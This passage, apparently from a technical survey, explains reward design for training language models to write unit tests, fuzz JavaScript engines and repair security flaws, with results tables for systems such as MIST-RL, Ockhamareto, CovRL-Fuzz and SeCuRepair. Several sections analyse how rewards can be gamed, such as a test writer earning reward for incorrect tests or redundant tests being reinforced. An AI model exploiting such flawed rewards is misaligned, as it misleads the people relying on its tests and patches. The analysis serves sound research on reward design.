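or 0 if the test fails. If a function has 20 lines and the earlier tests cover 12, a new test that reaches four more earns 4/8, or 0.5. A test that reaches one of the last two lines also earns 0.5. Dividing by the remaining lines therefore keeps the reward from shrinking as the suite grows. This matters because TestDecision uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so smaller rewards would mean smaller updates.

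Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on Python functions that they had kept out of training, with five tests for each function.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests that run without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts, no training | 51.4% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| TestDecision's prompts, no training | 59.3% | 41.2% | 25.1% |
| TestDecision's prompts and training | 69.7% | 57.1% | 67.1% |

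Marking the unreached lines helped even without training, but training produced most of the improvement. The mutation score rose too, although the reward didn't include it. The trained model exposed 32.5% of the buggy programs in a test based on LiveCodeBench, up from 20.5%.

The coverage reward therefore did not teach this model to write empty checks, although the formula gives them an advantage. A test that accepts any value will nearly always pass, while a test that expects an exact value earns 0 if that value is wrong. The model may already have had a strong habit of checking exact values before training, and a longer run might have weakened it.

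### Why reward only what a test adds

If a suite already covers 90% of a program and the reward for each new test is the suite's total coverage, a copy of an earlier test earns 0.9. If the model writes the whole suite at once and total coverage is the only reward, copies don't lower the score, so training doesn't discourage them.

A reward for added coverage gives 0 to a test that copies an earlier one. TestDecision compares eight candidates for the next test, so a copy gets a negative advantage whenever another candidate adds coverage. The gains from all the tests still sum to the suite's total coverage, so the goal is the same, but only tests that add coverage get credit.

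Coverage and mutation score both have diminishing returns. Adding a test to a suite never gains more than adding the same test to a smaller part of that suite, because anything new to the whole suite must also be new to the part. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If F is the coverage or mutation score, suite B contains all of suite A, and x is a new test, then

F(B with x) − F(B) ≤ F(A with x) − F(A).

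In the delivery example, the test that 80 returns 0 catches two mutants on its own. The test that 50 returns 0 catches the same two and two more, so if the suite already has it, adding the test at 80 catches no new mutants.

For measures with diminishing returns, always choosing the test that adds the most produces a suite that scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that number of tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues use this theorem to justify training a model one step at a time. The guarantee holds only if each choice is the best available, and a language model often misses the best test. The theorem therefore supports the design of the reward but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance for the trained model.

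### Rewarding the first test to catch a bug: MIST-RL

Wang, Yang and colleagues considered a mutation reward for TestDecision but rejected it because computing a mutation score took 76.5 seconds on average. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote their own lightweight tool for creating mutants for *MIST-RL* and based the reward on the mutants it produced.

The motivation was redundancy in tests from an existing model, CodeRM-8B. When it wrote 20 tests per problem, the first five accounted for over 85% of the final mutation score. About 60% of the later checks targeted code whose mutants earlier tests had already caught.

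MIST-RL gives each test credit only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has caught. If the delivery tests check the exact fees for orders of 80, 20, 50 and 90, in that sequence, they catch 2, 1, 2 and 0 new mutants. Mutants in more complex code count for more, and a useful test gets a small bonus for precise checks such as exact equality. A test that passes but catches nothing new gets a penalty that grows exponentially with the test's position in the suite. A test that fails on the original program gets a large penalty and ends the attempt.

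The penalty for redundancy discourages the model from adding redundant tests, which a reward of 0 might not. However, MIST-RL adds up a suite's rewards, divides by the square root of the number of tests and uses GRPO to turn the result into a single advantage shared by every test in the suite. The update therefore still reinforces a redundant test if the rest of the suite scores well.

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, MIST-RL caught 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B caught 45.5% with an average of 7.6. When Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs, the benefit was much smaller, and MIST-RL improved accuracy by 3.05% over the best earlier method. A large gain in mutation score may therefore make tests only slightly better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

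### Fewer and better tests: Ockhamareto

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, train a model to write a whole suite in one answer. They create the mutants for each function in advance, which cuts the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to about one. This removes much of the case for a predicted reward. The quality score for a suite is

0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

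or 0 if the suite doesn't run. Coverage has no weight. Huang and colleagues argue that mutation score already captures what coverage measures, and that a coverage reward would encourage tests that only check that some value comes back. They didn't train a version with a coverage reward to find out, and TestDecision's results suggest that this problem doesn't always appear. Leaving coverage out did little harm, though. It rose from 21.6% to 63.1% of statements anyway, since a test can't catch a bug in code it never runs.

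Ockhamareto adds a bonus for small suites. The trainer compares eight suites for the same function and gives the bonus to each suite that no other suite beats. One suite beats another if it has higher quality or fewer tests and is no worse on the other measure. Suppose one suite has two tests and a quality of 0.7, a second has three tests and a quality of 0.8, and a third has five tests and a quality of 0.8. The first two get the bonus, but the third does not, because the second has the same quality with two fewer tests.

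The bonus is 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for having fewer tests than the other winners. Huang and colleagues say that comparing suites this way avoids a fixed penalty for each additional test. The second part of the bonus partly reintroduces such a penalty, since 0.15 equals the reward for almost 19 percentage points of mutation score. The smallest suite in a group can also earn the full bonus while catching very few bugs. When Huang and colleagues doubled both parts of the bonus, the average suite shrank from 2.60 to 2.31 tests and the mutation score fell from 49.9% to 47.2%.

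Ockhamareto also gives each test its own credit. It takes the share of mutants that the test is the first to catch, subtracts the average for the suite's tests, halves the result and adds it to the advantage of that test's tokens. If a suite checks the exact delivery fees for orders of 50, 20 and then 80, the tests catch 4, 1 and 0 new mutants out of five, so the adjustments are +0.23, −0.07 and −0.17. The redundant test gets the largest penalty, as intended, but the test for an order of 20 also gets one, even though only it catches the change from 5 to 6. A high advantage for the whole suite can outweigh this penalty.

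Huang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3.5-4B on 2,126 Python functions, counting only the first five tests in each suite.

| Training | Mutation score | Average tests counted | Tests that pass on the reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| GRPO with the quality score alone | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

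Ockhamareto caught far more mutants than MIST-RL with 44% fewer tests. Its mutation score fell to 40.0% without the bonus for small suites and to 41.2% without the credit for individual tests. Each addition therefore helped a great deal even without the other. On programming contest problems, where the bugs were people's real mistakes, Ockhamareto rejected 44.6% of wrong submissions, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL.

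The comparison has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues built their own version of MIST-RL on the new base model. The other three models also wrote 12 to 16 tests per function on average, so the limit of five discarded most of their tests. But the limit probably doesn't explain Ockhamareto's whole lead. In a separate study of 100 functions without the limit, Ockhamareto came within 3 to 5 points of the best mutation score that any of the four models reached at each suite size, while MIST-RL was about 20 points behind.

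That study also suggests that no single suite size suits every function. For the typical function, more tests added little after the first three, but that number ranged from one to 14 across functions. Neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted the number.

These results leave open whether mutants make a better reward than coverage. Huang and colleagues didn't compare Ockhamareto with TestDecision, whose mutation score of 57.1% comes from a larger model and a different selection of functions. A fair comparison would train the same model twice and change only the reward.

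### Turning written tests into rewards for code

A model that writes good tests can supply rewards for a model that writes code. Masud and colleagues list three such systems in their survey: AceCoder, CURE and UTRL.

AceCoder prepares its tests before reinforcement learning begins. A language model writes test cases for existing programming problems, and a strong coding model writes a solution to each problem. AceCoder discards the test cases that this solution fails. It uses the remaining tests to score the policy's programs directly, or to rank sample programs for training a reward model. If the solution is wrong, AceCoder may discard correct tests and keep ones that expect the same wrong answer.

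*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* describes UTRL, which trains two models against each other. The test writer is rewarded for exposing faults in the code writer's programs, and the code writer is rewarded for passing the tests. As the code writer improves, simple tests stop finding faults, so the test writer has to produce harder ones. Bruches and colleagues report that a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than both GPT-4.1 and a version trained with supervised learning.

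CURE also trains a coder and a tester together. According to Bruches and colleagues, each learns from the other's output without needing a correct program for every problem. The resulting models outperformed others of similar size at writing code, and the tester helped choose among several candidate programs.

### When the tests and the code learn together

Training both models removes the need for a fixed test suite, but mistakes in the tests can then affect both. Suppose both models make the same error on the median task and compute the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 2. The tester's test requires 2, the coder's program returns 2, and the test passes. A correct program would return 2.5 and fail. If the models earn reward for agreeing, training strengthens the shared mistake, and more attempts won't reveal it. The false positive repeats every time, and this kind of verifier error did lasting damage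 in the arithmetic experiments described earlier.

A test writer that earns reward for finding faults can also earn it for writing incorrect tests. If its test expects the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 to be 3 instead of 2.5, every correct program fails. Without an independent check, this failure looks like a fault in the code, so the test writer earns reward for its mistake and the code writer loses reward for a correct answer.

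TestDecision, MIST-RL and Ockhamareto guard against both problems by running each test on a program assumed to be correct. When no such program exists, another source of trusted answers is needed. Rajan's audit found that model-written tests are wrong too often to use unchecked. If each test is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three tests in a suite are right only 51% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward would reject a correct program on about half the tasks.

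The two models can also improve at different speeds. The code writer stops learning if it passes every test or fails every one, as does the test writer if none of its tests finds a fault. The test writer may also adapt too closely to the current code writer. For example, once the code writer has learned to sort lists before finding the median, tests with unsorted lists no longer find faults, so the test writer may stop producing them. The code writer could then lose the skill without losing any reward. Keeping some earlier tests in the reward would reduce this risk but require running more tests.

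## Fuzzing with rewards for rarely executed code

A unit test needs an expected answer, such as a delivery fee of 5 for an order of 20, but fuzzing does not. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs and watches for crashes, memory errors and other faults that are wrong whatever the correct output is. Most inputs cause no fault, so crashes alone give a fuzzer little guidance on what to try next. Fuzzers therefore also use coverage, usually to decide which inputs to keep and, in a few systems, as a reward for training a language model.

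### The coverage-guided loop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made coverage-guided fuzzing popular. AFL starts with a queue of sample inputs, called seeds. It picks an input from the queue, changes part of it at random, and runs the program on the result while recording which edges (transitions between blocks of code) the run takes. If the run takes an edge that no earlier input reached, AFL adds the changed input to the queue; otherwise it discards it. Each saved input becomes a starting point for further changes, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

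Random changes work badly on programs that accept only well-formed input. A JavaScript engine, the part of a web browser that runs the code in web pages, rejects an input with a missing bracket as a syntax error and stops with a semantic error if the code uses a variable that doesn't exist. In both cases, most of the engine's code never runs.

A language model that has learned JavaScript can make the changes instead. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) hides parts of a seed and has a model fill the gaps. The model's text can replace existing tokens, add new ones, or join pieces of two seeds. The rest of the loop works as in AFL.

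This substitution alone did not reliably help. The table shows results for V8, the engine in Google Chrome, after five hours of fuzzing with models not trained for the task. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Source of the changes | Invalid inputs | Edges reached by valid inputs | Edges reached by all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 88.8% | 44,705 | 53,936 |
| InCoder, filling gaps | 49.1% | 46,427 | 47,385 |
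| StarCoder, following a written instruction | 82.7% | 41,331 | 45,034 |
| CodeT5+, filling gaps | 62.7% | 55,459 | 56,576 |

InCoder produced far fewer invalid inputs than random changes did, but reached 12% fewer edges. Eom and colleagues suggest this is because a language model tends to generate likely continuations, so its inputs resemble one another. Having fewer invalid inputs may also have reduced InCoder's coverage, because invalid inputs run code too, such as the code that handles errors. In the table, random changes reached about 9,200 edges through invalid inputs alone, while InCoder reached fewer than 1,000 that way. The result was different on JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari, where every untrained model beat random changes by 13% to 27%.

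### Three ways to reward coverage

Eom and colleagues wanted to train the model to make changes that reach new code, and compared three rewards. The first and simplest is 1 if an input reaches any new edge and 0 if it doesn't. The second, which they found in earlier fuzzers that used reinforcement learning, is the number of edges an input reaches divided by the number that all inputs have reached so far. The third, their own, gives more weight to edges that few earlier inputs have reached.

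Suppose a fuzzer has reached 1,000 edges. A repetitive input covers 800 of them and no new ones. An exploratory input covers only 100 edges, but five are new, which brings the total to 1,005.

| Reward | Repetitive input | Exploratory input |
|---|---|---|
| Any new coverage | 0 | 1 |
| Share of known coverage | 800/1,000 = 0.8 | 100/1,005 ≈ 0.1 |

The share reward is eight times as high for the input that reached no new edges. Training on this reward would favor long programs that run a lot of code that earlier inputs had already covered. The yes-or-no reward ranks the two inputs correctly, but it is 1 whether an input reaches one new edge or five hundred.

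The weighted reward borrows a method from text search called TF-IDF. A word that appears in almost every document is little help in telling documents apart, so search software gives rare words more weight. In CovRL, edges take the place of words and saved inputs take the place of documents. Taking the same edge many times in one run counts once, so an input can't raise its score by repeating a line. Apart from a constant that depends on the size of the coverage record, the weight of an edge is

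log(N / (1 + n)),

where n is the number of seeds that have reached the edge and N is a total for the distinct coverage collected so far. If N is 1,000, a new edge has a weight of 6.9, an edge that 99 seeds have reached has a weight of 2.3, and one that 999 seeds have reached has a weight of 0.

The reward depends on the sum of these weights over every edge an input reaches. If 999 seeds had reached each known edge, the repetitive input's sum would be 0 and the exploratory input's would be 5 × 6.9, or about 35. If only 99 had, the sums would be about 1,842 and 253. The weighting therefore reduces the advantage of repeating known code, but reverses it only when seeds reach that code very often.

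Finally, the formula converts the sum to a reward between 0.5 and 1. If s is the sum after scaling by the constant, the reward works out to s/(1 + s) when s is above 1, and 0.5 otherwise. A scaled sum of 3 gives a reward of 0.75, and one of 9 gives 0.9. The reward grows more slowly as the sum increases, so it differs little between inputs that all reach a lot of code.

Only valid inputs receive this reward. Inputs with a syntax error receive −1.0 and those with a semantic error receive −0.5, which resembles CodeRL's graded penalties for programs that don't compile or that crash.

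### The retraining cycle

The complete system, CovRL-Fuzz, changes seeds with a mutator, a version of CodeT5+ with only 220 million parameters. After a fixed number of changes, the system retrains on the results of the latest round of fuzzing. A second copy of CodeT5+, the rewarder, first learns to predict the rewards. PPO then updates the mutator, with a KL term meant to keep it close to its previous version. Retraining takes about 10 minutes and happens about every two and a half hours.

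The system also recalculates the edge weights after each cycle, because an edge that was rare may have become common, and its weight should then fall. To avoid sudden jumps in the reward, the system sets each new weight to 60% of the old weight plus 40% of the weight calculated from the latest coverage.

According to the pseudocode in the preprint, an input enters the training data only if it reached new coverage. Invalid inputs can qualify, since a malformed program may trigger an error message that no earlier input did. The penalties then discourage the model from producing more like them. But if every training example reached new coverage, the yes-or-no reward would be 1 for all of them, and training on it would amount to imitating every successful change equally.

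### What the rarity weighting achieved

The preprint compares the three rewards on V8, again averaging five runs of five hours each. All four models in the table use CodeT5+ to fill gaps. The supervised model was trained to fill gaps in a collection of JavaScript files, without a coverage reward.

| Training | Invalid inputs | Edges reached by valid inputs | Edges reached by all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
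| Supervised only | 74.9% | 58,230 | 61,947 |
| Reward for any new coverage | 71.8% | 55,678 | 57,735 |
| Reward for share of known coverage | 74.2% | 57,401 | 61,331 |
| Reward weighted by rarity | 61.5% | 71,319 | 74,574 |

Fuzzers trained with the two simpler rewards did no better than the supervised one, but the fuzzer trained with the weighted reward reached 20% more edges. Its five hours included retraining, while the supervised model's training time wasn't counted. At one retraining every two and a half hours, a five-hour run would include only about two rounds, so the improvement came quickly.

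The advantage over supervised training was 33% on JavaScriptCore, 6% on JerryScript (a small engine for devices with little memory) and 3% on ChakraCore (which Microsoft developed for its Edge browser). The way AFL records coverage may hide part of the advantage on ChakraCore. AFL uses a fixed-size table, here with 131,072 entries, and several edges can share an entry. By the end of the ChakraCore runs, about three-quarters of the entries were in use, so AFL would often have missed a new edge because its entry was already taken. The same collisions would also leave some new code unrewarded.

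It is less clear that rarity explains the gain. The weighted reward also gives every valid input at least 0.5, while the share reward gives only 0.1 to a valid input that reaches 10% of the known edges. The preprint's loss function multiplies each example by its reward without subtracting an average, so a higher minimum pushes the model harder toward valid inputs. The fall in invalid inputs from 74.2% to 61.5% is consistent with this. A model trained with a constant reward for every valid discovery would help separate the two effects, but the preprint's comparison doesn't include one.

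Another test in the preprint suggests that tracking rarity closely matters less than the main result implies. Eom and colleagues varied how much of the old rarity weights each update kept. Keeping 60% gave the best coverage, 74,574 edges, but keeping 100%, which means the weights never change, still gave 72,218. Most of the improvement over supervised training therefore remained even without updating which edges counted as rare.

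### Bugs found

Eom and colleagues also compared CovRL-Fuzz with five existing fuzzers on the four engines, using five 24-hour runs of each. CovRL-Fuzz reached more edges than the best of the others on every engine, by 8% on ChakraCore and 69% on V8. It found 13 distinct bugs, eight of which no other fuzzer found. The next best fuzzer found four.

In a separate campaign that ran for a week on each of eight engines, it found 48 bugs, 39 of them previously unknown. Eleven received CVE numbers, which identify security flaws in a public catalog but don't show that a flaw is serious. The peer-reviewed version, *Fuzzing JavaScript Interpreters with Coverage-Guided Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Based Mutation* (2024), appeared at the software testing conference ISSTA. It describes the same method and raises the totals to 58 bugs, of which 50 were previously unknown and 15 received CVE numbers.

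These bugs were found in real software, so they are stronger evidence of usefulness than any coverage figure, but they don't show how much the reward contributed. The experiment that compared rewards measured coverage and invalid inputs but not bugs, and the other fuzzers differed from CovRL-Fuzz in much more than their training. A supervised CodeT5+ in the same fuzzing loop might have found many of the same bugs.

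### When more coverage doesn't mean more bugs

CovRL-Fuzz had its largest coverage lead over other fuzzers on V8, but the 24-hour comparison found no bugs there. The week-long campaign in the preprint found two, and others had already reported both. JerryScript and another small engine, escargot, accounted for 28 of the 48 bugs. Bugs in V8 are probably harder to find because it has been tested far more. A coverage reward can't take this into account, because it is the same for equally rare edges whether the code is well tested or unexamined.

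Some of the rival fuzzers also reached more code than others but found fewer bugs. Montage, which uses an older kind of language model, had the highest coverage of any rival on JavaScriptCore and ChakraCore but found no bugs. A fuzzer that swaps tokens at random covered less of both engines and found four bugs in all. But three of those were in JerryScript, where it also covered more code than Montage, so coverage and bug counts match better in that engine than the totals suggest. With so few bugs, a single discovery can change the ranking.

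Extra training also improved one part of the reward while worsening the other. Eom and colleagues normally train on the new data once per cycle. When they made more passes on V8, the model wrote fewer invalid inputs but reached less code.

| Passes over the data in each cycle | Invalid inputs | Edges reached by all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (supervised only) | 74.9% | 61,947 |
| 1 | 61.5% | 74,574 |
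| 2 | 59.4% | 69,764 |
| 3 | 56.9% | 69,517 |

They attribute the fall to overfitting, which may limit the variety of the inputs. This reward carries that risk because it scores each input separately, while a campaign's coverage depends on how much its inputs differ. The weights change only between cycles, so several similar inputs can earn a high reward in the same cycle. TestDecision's reward for unit tests handles this better by subtracting what earlier tests in the suite already cover.

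### How well coverage predicts bug finding

Eom and colleagues justify rewarding coverage by citing a 2008 estimate by the security researcher Charlie Miller that a 1% increase in coverage is associated with a 0.92% higher probability of finding bugs. If that ratio held for larger increases, the 20% gain on V8 would raise the probability by about 18%, which is too small an effect to detect by counting a dozen bugs.

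Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) collected much more data for *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which they reduced to 235 distinct bugs by removing duplicates, partly by hand.

Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means that the two always rise in step. But on each program, ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs gave two rankings with a correlation of only about 0.5. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the measures usually gave opposite rankings on 10% to 20% of programs.

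These results are compatible because they measure different things. The high correlation includes measurements taken throughout each campaign, and the totals of code reached and bugs found can never fall during a campaign. It shows that a fuzzer that keeps reaching new code also tends to keep finding bugs. The rankings compare different fuzzers, which is more like choosing between two rewards.

Coverage also becomes less informative late in a campaign. In these experiments, the fuzzers reached most of the code they would ever reach within the first 15 minutes, partly because they began with good seeds. They kept finding bugs as coverage rose slowly. Böhme and colleagues note that a fuzzer might still find bugs after it stops reaching new branches, since a line can work for one value and fail for another. At that point, a reward for new coverage would be zero for every input.

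A later study, *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), makes coverage look better. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, asked whether the disagreement came from coverage or from the bug counts. They repeatedly split the programs at random into two halves and checked whether the fuzzers ranked in the same order on both. The programs came from FuzzBench, which supplied the 2022 data, and Magma, which contains 138 known bugs that its developers put back into current software.

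| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on half of the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug counts on the first half did. Bugs are so rare there that a fuzzer's rank depends heavily on which programs are in the test. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. The moderate agreement in the 2022 study therefore partly reflects noisy bug counts, and the same noise affects comparisons such as 13 bugs against four.

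This evidence supports coverage more strongly than the studies of developers' unit tests do, because most of these fuzzers already search for new coverage. But none of them trains a language model. A trained policy could learn kinds of input that reach new code without stressing it, and neither study could detect this. The most direct check would be to train the same model with different coverage rewards and count the bugs each version finds over many long campaigns.

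### Other ways to learn from fuzzing

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to fuzzing before CovRL-Fuzz, mostly with smaller neural networks. Masud and colleagues describe RLF (2022), whose reward combines coverage with the discovery of vulnerabilities.

*BertRLFuzzer* (Jha, Scott and colleagues, 2023) combined reinforcement learning with BERT, an early language model, to test websites for security holes. The model changes sample inputs from a known class of attack. It gets a penalty when the site's filter blocks the result, and it learns from the inputs that get through. On nine test sites, it needed 54% less time than the nearest competitor to find its first working attack. This reward measures the goal directly, whereas coverage is only a proxy. It is practical when successes are fairly common, as they can be when the sample inputs already resemble attacks, but in a mature JavaScript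 engine almost every attempt would get no reward.

Supervised training avoids designing a reward. In *FUZZCODER*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran AFL on eight programs that read images, audio and other files, and collected the changes that led to a new path or a crash. They then trained language models to predict where to change a file and which of 12 simple operations to apply. This is similar to training with a yes-or-no coverage reward, except that the model learns only from another fuzzer's successes, not from its own attempts. LLAMAFUZZ (2024) also uses supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of inputs from before and after a change.

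In the FuzzCoder experiments on `readelf`, a tool that displays the contents of program files, the best model's changes were effective 4.6 times as often as AFL's. On `objdump`, a similar tool, the best large model's changes were effective 3.1 times as often as AFL's. A small network of an older type reached 2.8 times AFL's rate on `objdump` and beat most of the large models.

### Coverage after CovRL-Fuzz

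Little published work trains a language model on coverage. In their discussion of fuzzing, Masud and colleagues name only RLF and the later CovRL-Fuzz as examples of coverage rewards. More of the recent work uses coverage to train a smaller component or to guide a model whose weights stay fixed.

Several of these systems test processors, using short sequences of machine instructions as inputs. *ReFuzz* (2025) reuses existing tests and learns which one to run next. Its reward is the coverage a test adds. Its choice depends on how much of the processor earlier tests have covered, because a test that helps at 55% coverage may add nothing at 65%. The method is a bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks from a list of options and tracks which ones lead to reward. *Clutch Control* (2025) uses a bandit to choose changes when fuzzing JavaScript engines.

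*HiFuzz* (2026) trains two agents to build test programs for processors, one planning the program and the other filling in its blocks. New coverage is rare and comes late, so the system adds a second reward for blocks that are unlike earlier ones. It keeps the advantage estimates from the two rewards separate during training. Like partial credit for code, the novelty reward gives the agents something to learn from when they reach no new coverage, but a block can be unusual without reaching anything new.

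Language models are also used in hardware testing. *Beyond Random Inputs* (2024) uses them along with PPO. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists training agents to expand coverage as a direction for future research.

Coding agents offer an alternative to retraining. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) gave an agent the source code of a Java library and asked it to write a generator, a small program that produces random but meaningful inputs for that library. The agent ran its generator and used the results to improve it, without any change to the agent's weights. The agents' generators reached more branches than human-written ones on six of seven libraries, and the difference was statistically significant on four.

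Some of the agents also received a report on important decisions in the code. In a compiler for a simplified version of Python, for example, 822 inputs reached a check on the `+` operator. Of these, 798 took a branch that leads to 10 blocks of code and only 24 took a branch that leads to 40, so the report pointed the agent to the less-used branch. CovRL's weights would also favor that branch, but only because few inputs had reached it. The amount of code behind a branch is a better reason to explore it, because weights based on rarity alone would equally favor a rare branch that leads to no further code.

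This feedback improved the generators from one version to the next, but agents without it ended with similar coverage. The coverage-guided loop, which saves and changes inputs that reach new code, typically raised coverage by less than 3% over running the agent's generator at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. The loop still made a significant difference for the human-written generators.

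Vikram's result weakens the case for training a model on coverage, at least for programs whose source code an agent can read. An agent can learn from the code what a valid and interesting input looks like, while CovRL-Fuzz has to discover it through trial and error. Once an agent has written a generator, the generator also runs without a language model. But the experiment compared agents with human-written generators, not with a trained mutator, and its main measure was coverage, so it doesn't show which approach would find more bugs.

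## Rewards for repairing security vulnerabilities

Fuzzing can find an input that exposes a security flaw, but it doesn't repair the flaw. Rewards for training a model to repair security flaws are harder to design than rewards for fixing ordinary bugs. A security fix has to stop every input an attacker might try, but a bug report usually contains at most one such input, and a project's tests mostly check normal use.

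### What counts as a repaired vulnerability

Suppose a program stores 100 records in a table, numbered 0 to 99, and returns the record a user asks for. It doesn't check the number, so a request for record 250 reads memory outside the table and may reveal private data. That request is a proof-of-vulnerability input, meaning an input that triggers a known flaw. The developers' fix rejects any number of 100 or more.

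A patch's resemblance to the developers' fix is the weakest evidence that a model has repaired this flaw. The evidence is better if the known input no longer triggers the flaw, and better still if the program's own tests also pass. It is strongest if related inputs, here requests for records 150 and 1,000, also fail to trigger the flaw. The table shows how five patches would do.

| Patch | Resembles the fix | Blocks the request for 250 | Passes the program's tests | Blocks requests for 150 and 1,000 | Correct |
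|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects numbers of 1,000 or more | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects every request | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rejects numbers above 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects numbers above 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejects numbers of 100 or more, but in a different function | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The patch that rejects numbers of 1,000 or more doesn't block the known request, but it differs from the fix by one digit, so a text comparison like SWE-RL's would score it highly. The same comparison could give the last patch a much lower score, even though that patch is correct.

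Rejecting every request blocks the attack by removing the feature, as many of GenProg's patches did, and the program's tests would catch this. The tests would not catch the patch that rejects numbers above 200, because they request only records that exist. The request for record 150 exposes that mistake. A patch that rejects numbers above 100 passes every check but is still wrong, because a request for record 100 reads just past the end of the table. Trying more related inputs makes such a mistake less likely to go undetected, but can't rule it out.

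A verifier that runs the code can also reject a correct patch. After the repair, the known input might trigger a second bug, and a verifier that looks only for a crash would count the repair as a failure. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 report makes the general point that a crash alone is a poor reward because it may come from a different bug. A correct patch can also fail a test that expects the old, unsafe behavior.

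### Rewards based on textual similarity

Large collections of security fixes often contain only the code before and after each repair, without a working build of the project or an input that triggers the flaw. Masud and colleagues recommend rewarding similarity to the reference fix when no useful signal from running the code is available.

SecRepair is an early example, built on the language model CodeGen2. Islam, Khoury and colleagues (2024) designed it to identify a flaw, write a fix and explain the problem in a code comment. In *LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward*, they describe using reinforcement learning with a "semantic reward" to generate the comments. According to Masud and colleagues, SecRepair's reward combines two similarity scores, CodeBLEU and BERTScore. CodeBLEU measures overlap in wording, grammatical structure and data flow.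 BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of each token, so different tokens with similar meanings can still match.

A related system, SecureCode, applies both scores to the repaired code itself. *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Islam, Karkevandi and Najafirad, 2024) gives the example of a function that copies text, where the fix adds one line to mark where the text ends. Code without that line is almost identical to the fixed code, so supervised training gives the model little reason to add it.

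A similarity reward for the whole function would have the same weakness. SecureCode reduces this weakness by using CodeBLEU to compare only the new lines with the reference fix. It also uses BERTScore, which is meant to preserve what the rest of the function does.

### SeCuRepair: comparing what the code does

A reward for similar wording penalizes a correct patch that the model writes in its own way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, tried to reduce this penalty by also comparing the structure of the two programs. A patch that doesn't parse as valid code gets 0. Otherwise the reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

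- the overlap in short sequences of tokens;
- the share of the reference fix's grammatical units that also appear in the patch;
- the share of its data-flow links that also appear in the patch;
- the similarity of the two control-flow graphs, which map the orders in which statements can run.

Rewriting `a > b` as `b < a` lowers the first score but leaves the control flow unchanged, so the patch keeps much of its reward. But in the records example, mistakenly rejecting numbers above 100 instead of numbers of 100 or more also leaves the data flow and control flow unchanged, so only the first two scores could detect the error. Adding unnecessary code to a patch doesn't lower the shares of grammatical units and data-flow links either, because both denominators depend only on the size of the reference fix.

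Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-5 mini. Each example classifies a flaw, traces its cause, plans a repair and then gives the patch. The team kept only the examples whose patches resembled the reference fix. They then trained the model with GRPO, using eight attempts per function. This stage began with repairs that change one or two places in a function and gradually added ones that change more.

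The team tested the model on functions from projects it had not trained on. The table shows average CodeBLEU scores (out of 100), which measure similarity to the reference fix. VulMaster is an earlier repair model.

| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| VulMaster | 26.33 | 11.62 |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 25.90 | 23.41 |
| SeCuRepair, supervised training only | 29.62 | 25.92 |
| SeCuRepair, with reinforcement learning | 36.13 | 31.27 |

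CodeBLEU measures nearly the same things as three of the four scores in the reward. The results therefore show that training raised the reward on new projects, but not that the model repaired more vulnerabilities.

Human ratings are a more independent check. Four people with experience in software security compared 309 patches from each system with the reference fixes and rated their similarity in meaning from 1 to 5. SeCuRepair averaged 2.83, GPT-4o 2.63 and VulMaster 1.99.

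Yang and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as a workable draft. SeCuRepair reached that score on 58% of the patches and GPT-4o on 50%, but a score of 3 includes incomplete fixes. SeCuRepair's advantage is small for patches that scored 4 or 5, which a developer could use almost unchanged. These made up 18% of its patches (55 of 309), compared with 16% (50) for GPT-4o. The raters judged how similar each patch was to the reference fix and didn't run any patches.

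### Vul-R2: a language model as the verifier

*Vul-R2* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to check patches. This model is given the vulnerable code, the reference fix and the new patch, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the patch solves the problem as the reference does. The reward is −2 if the verdict is no, and 1 plus a similarity score between 0 and 1 if it is yes. A separate reward is 1 if the trained model's response follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't.

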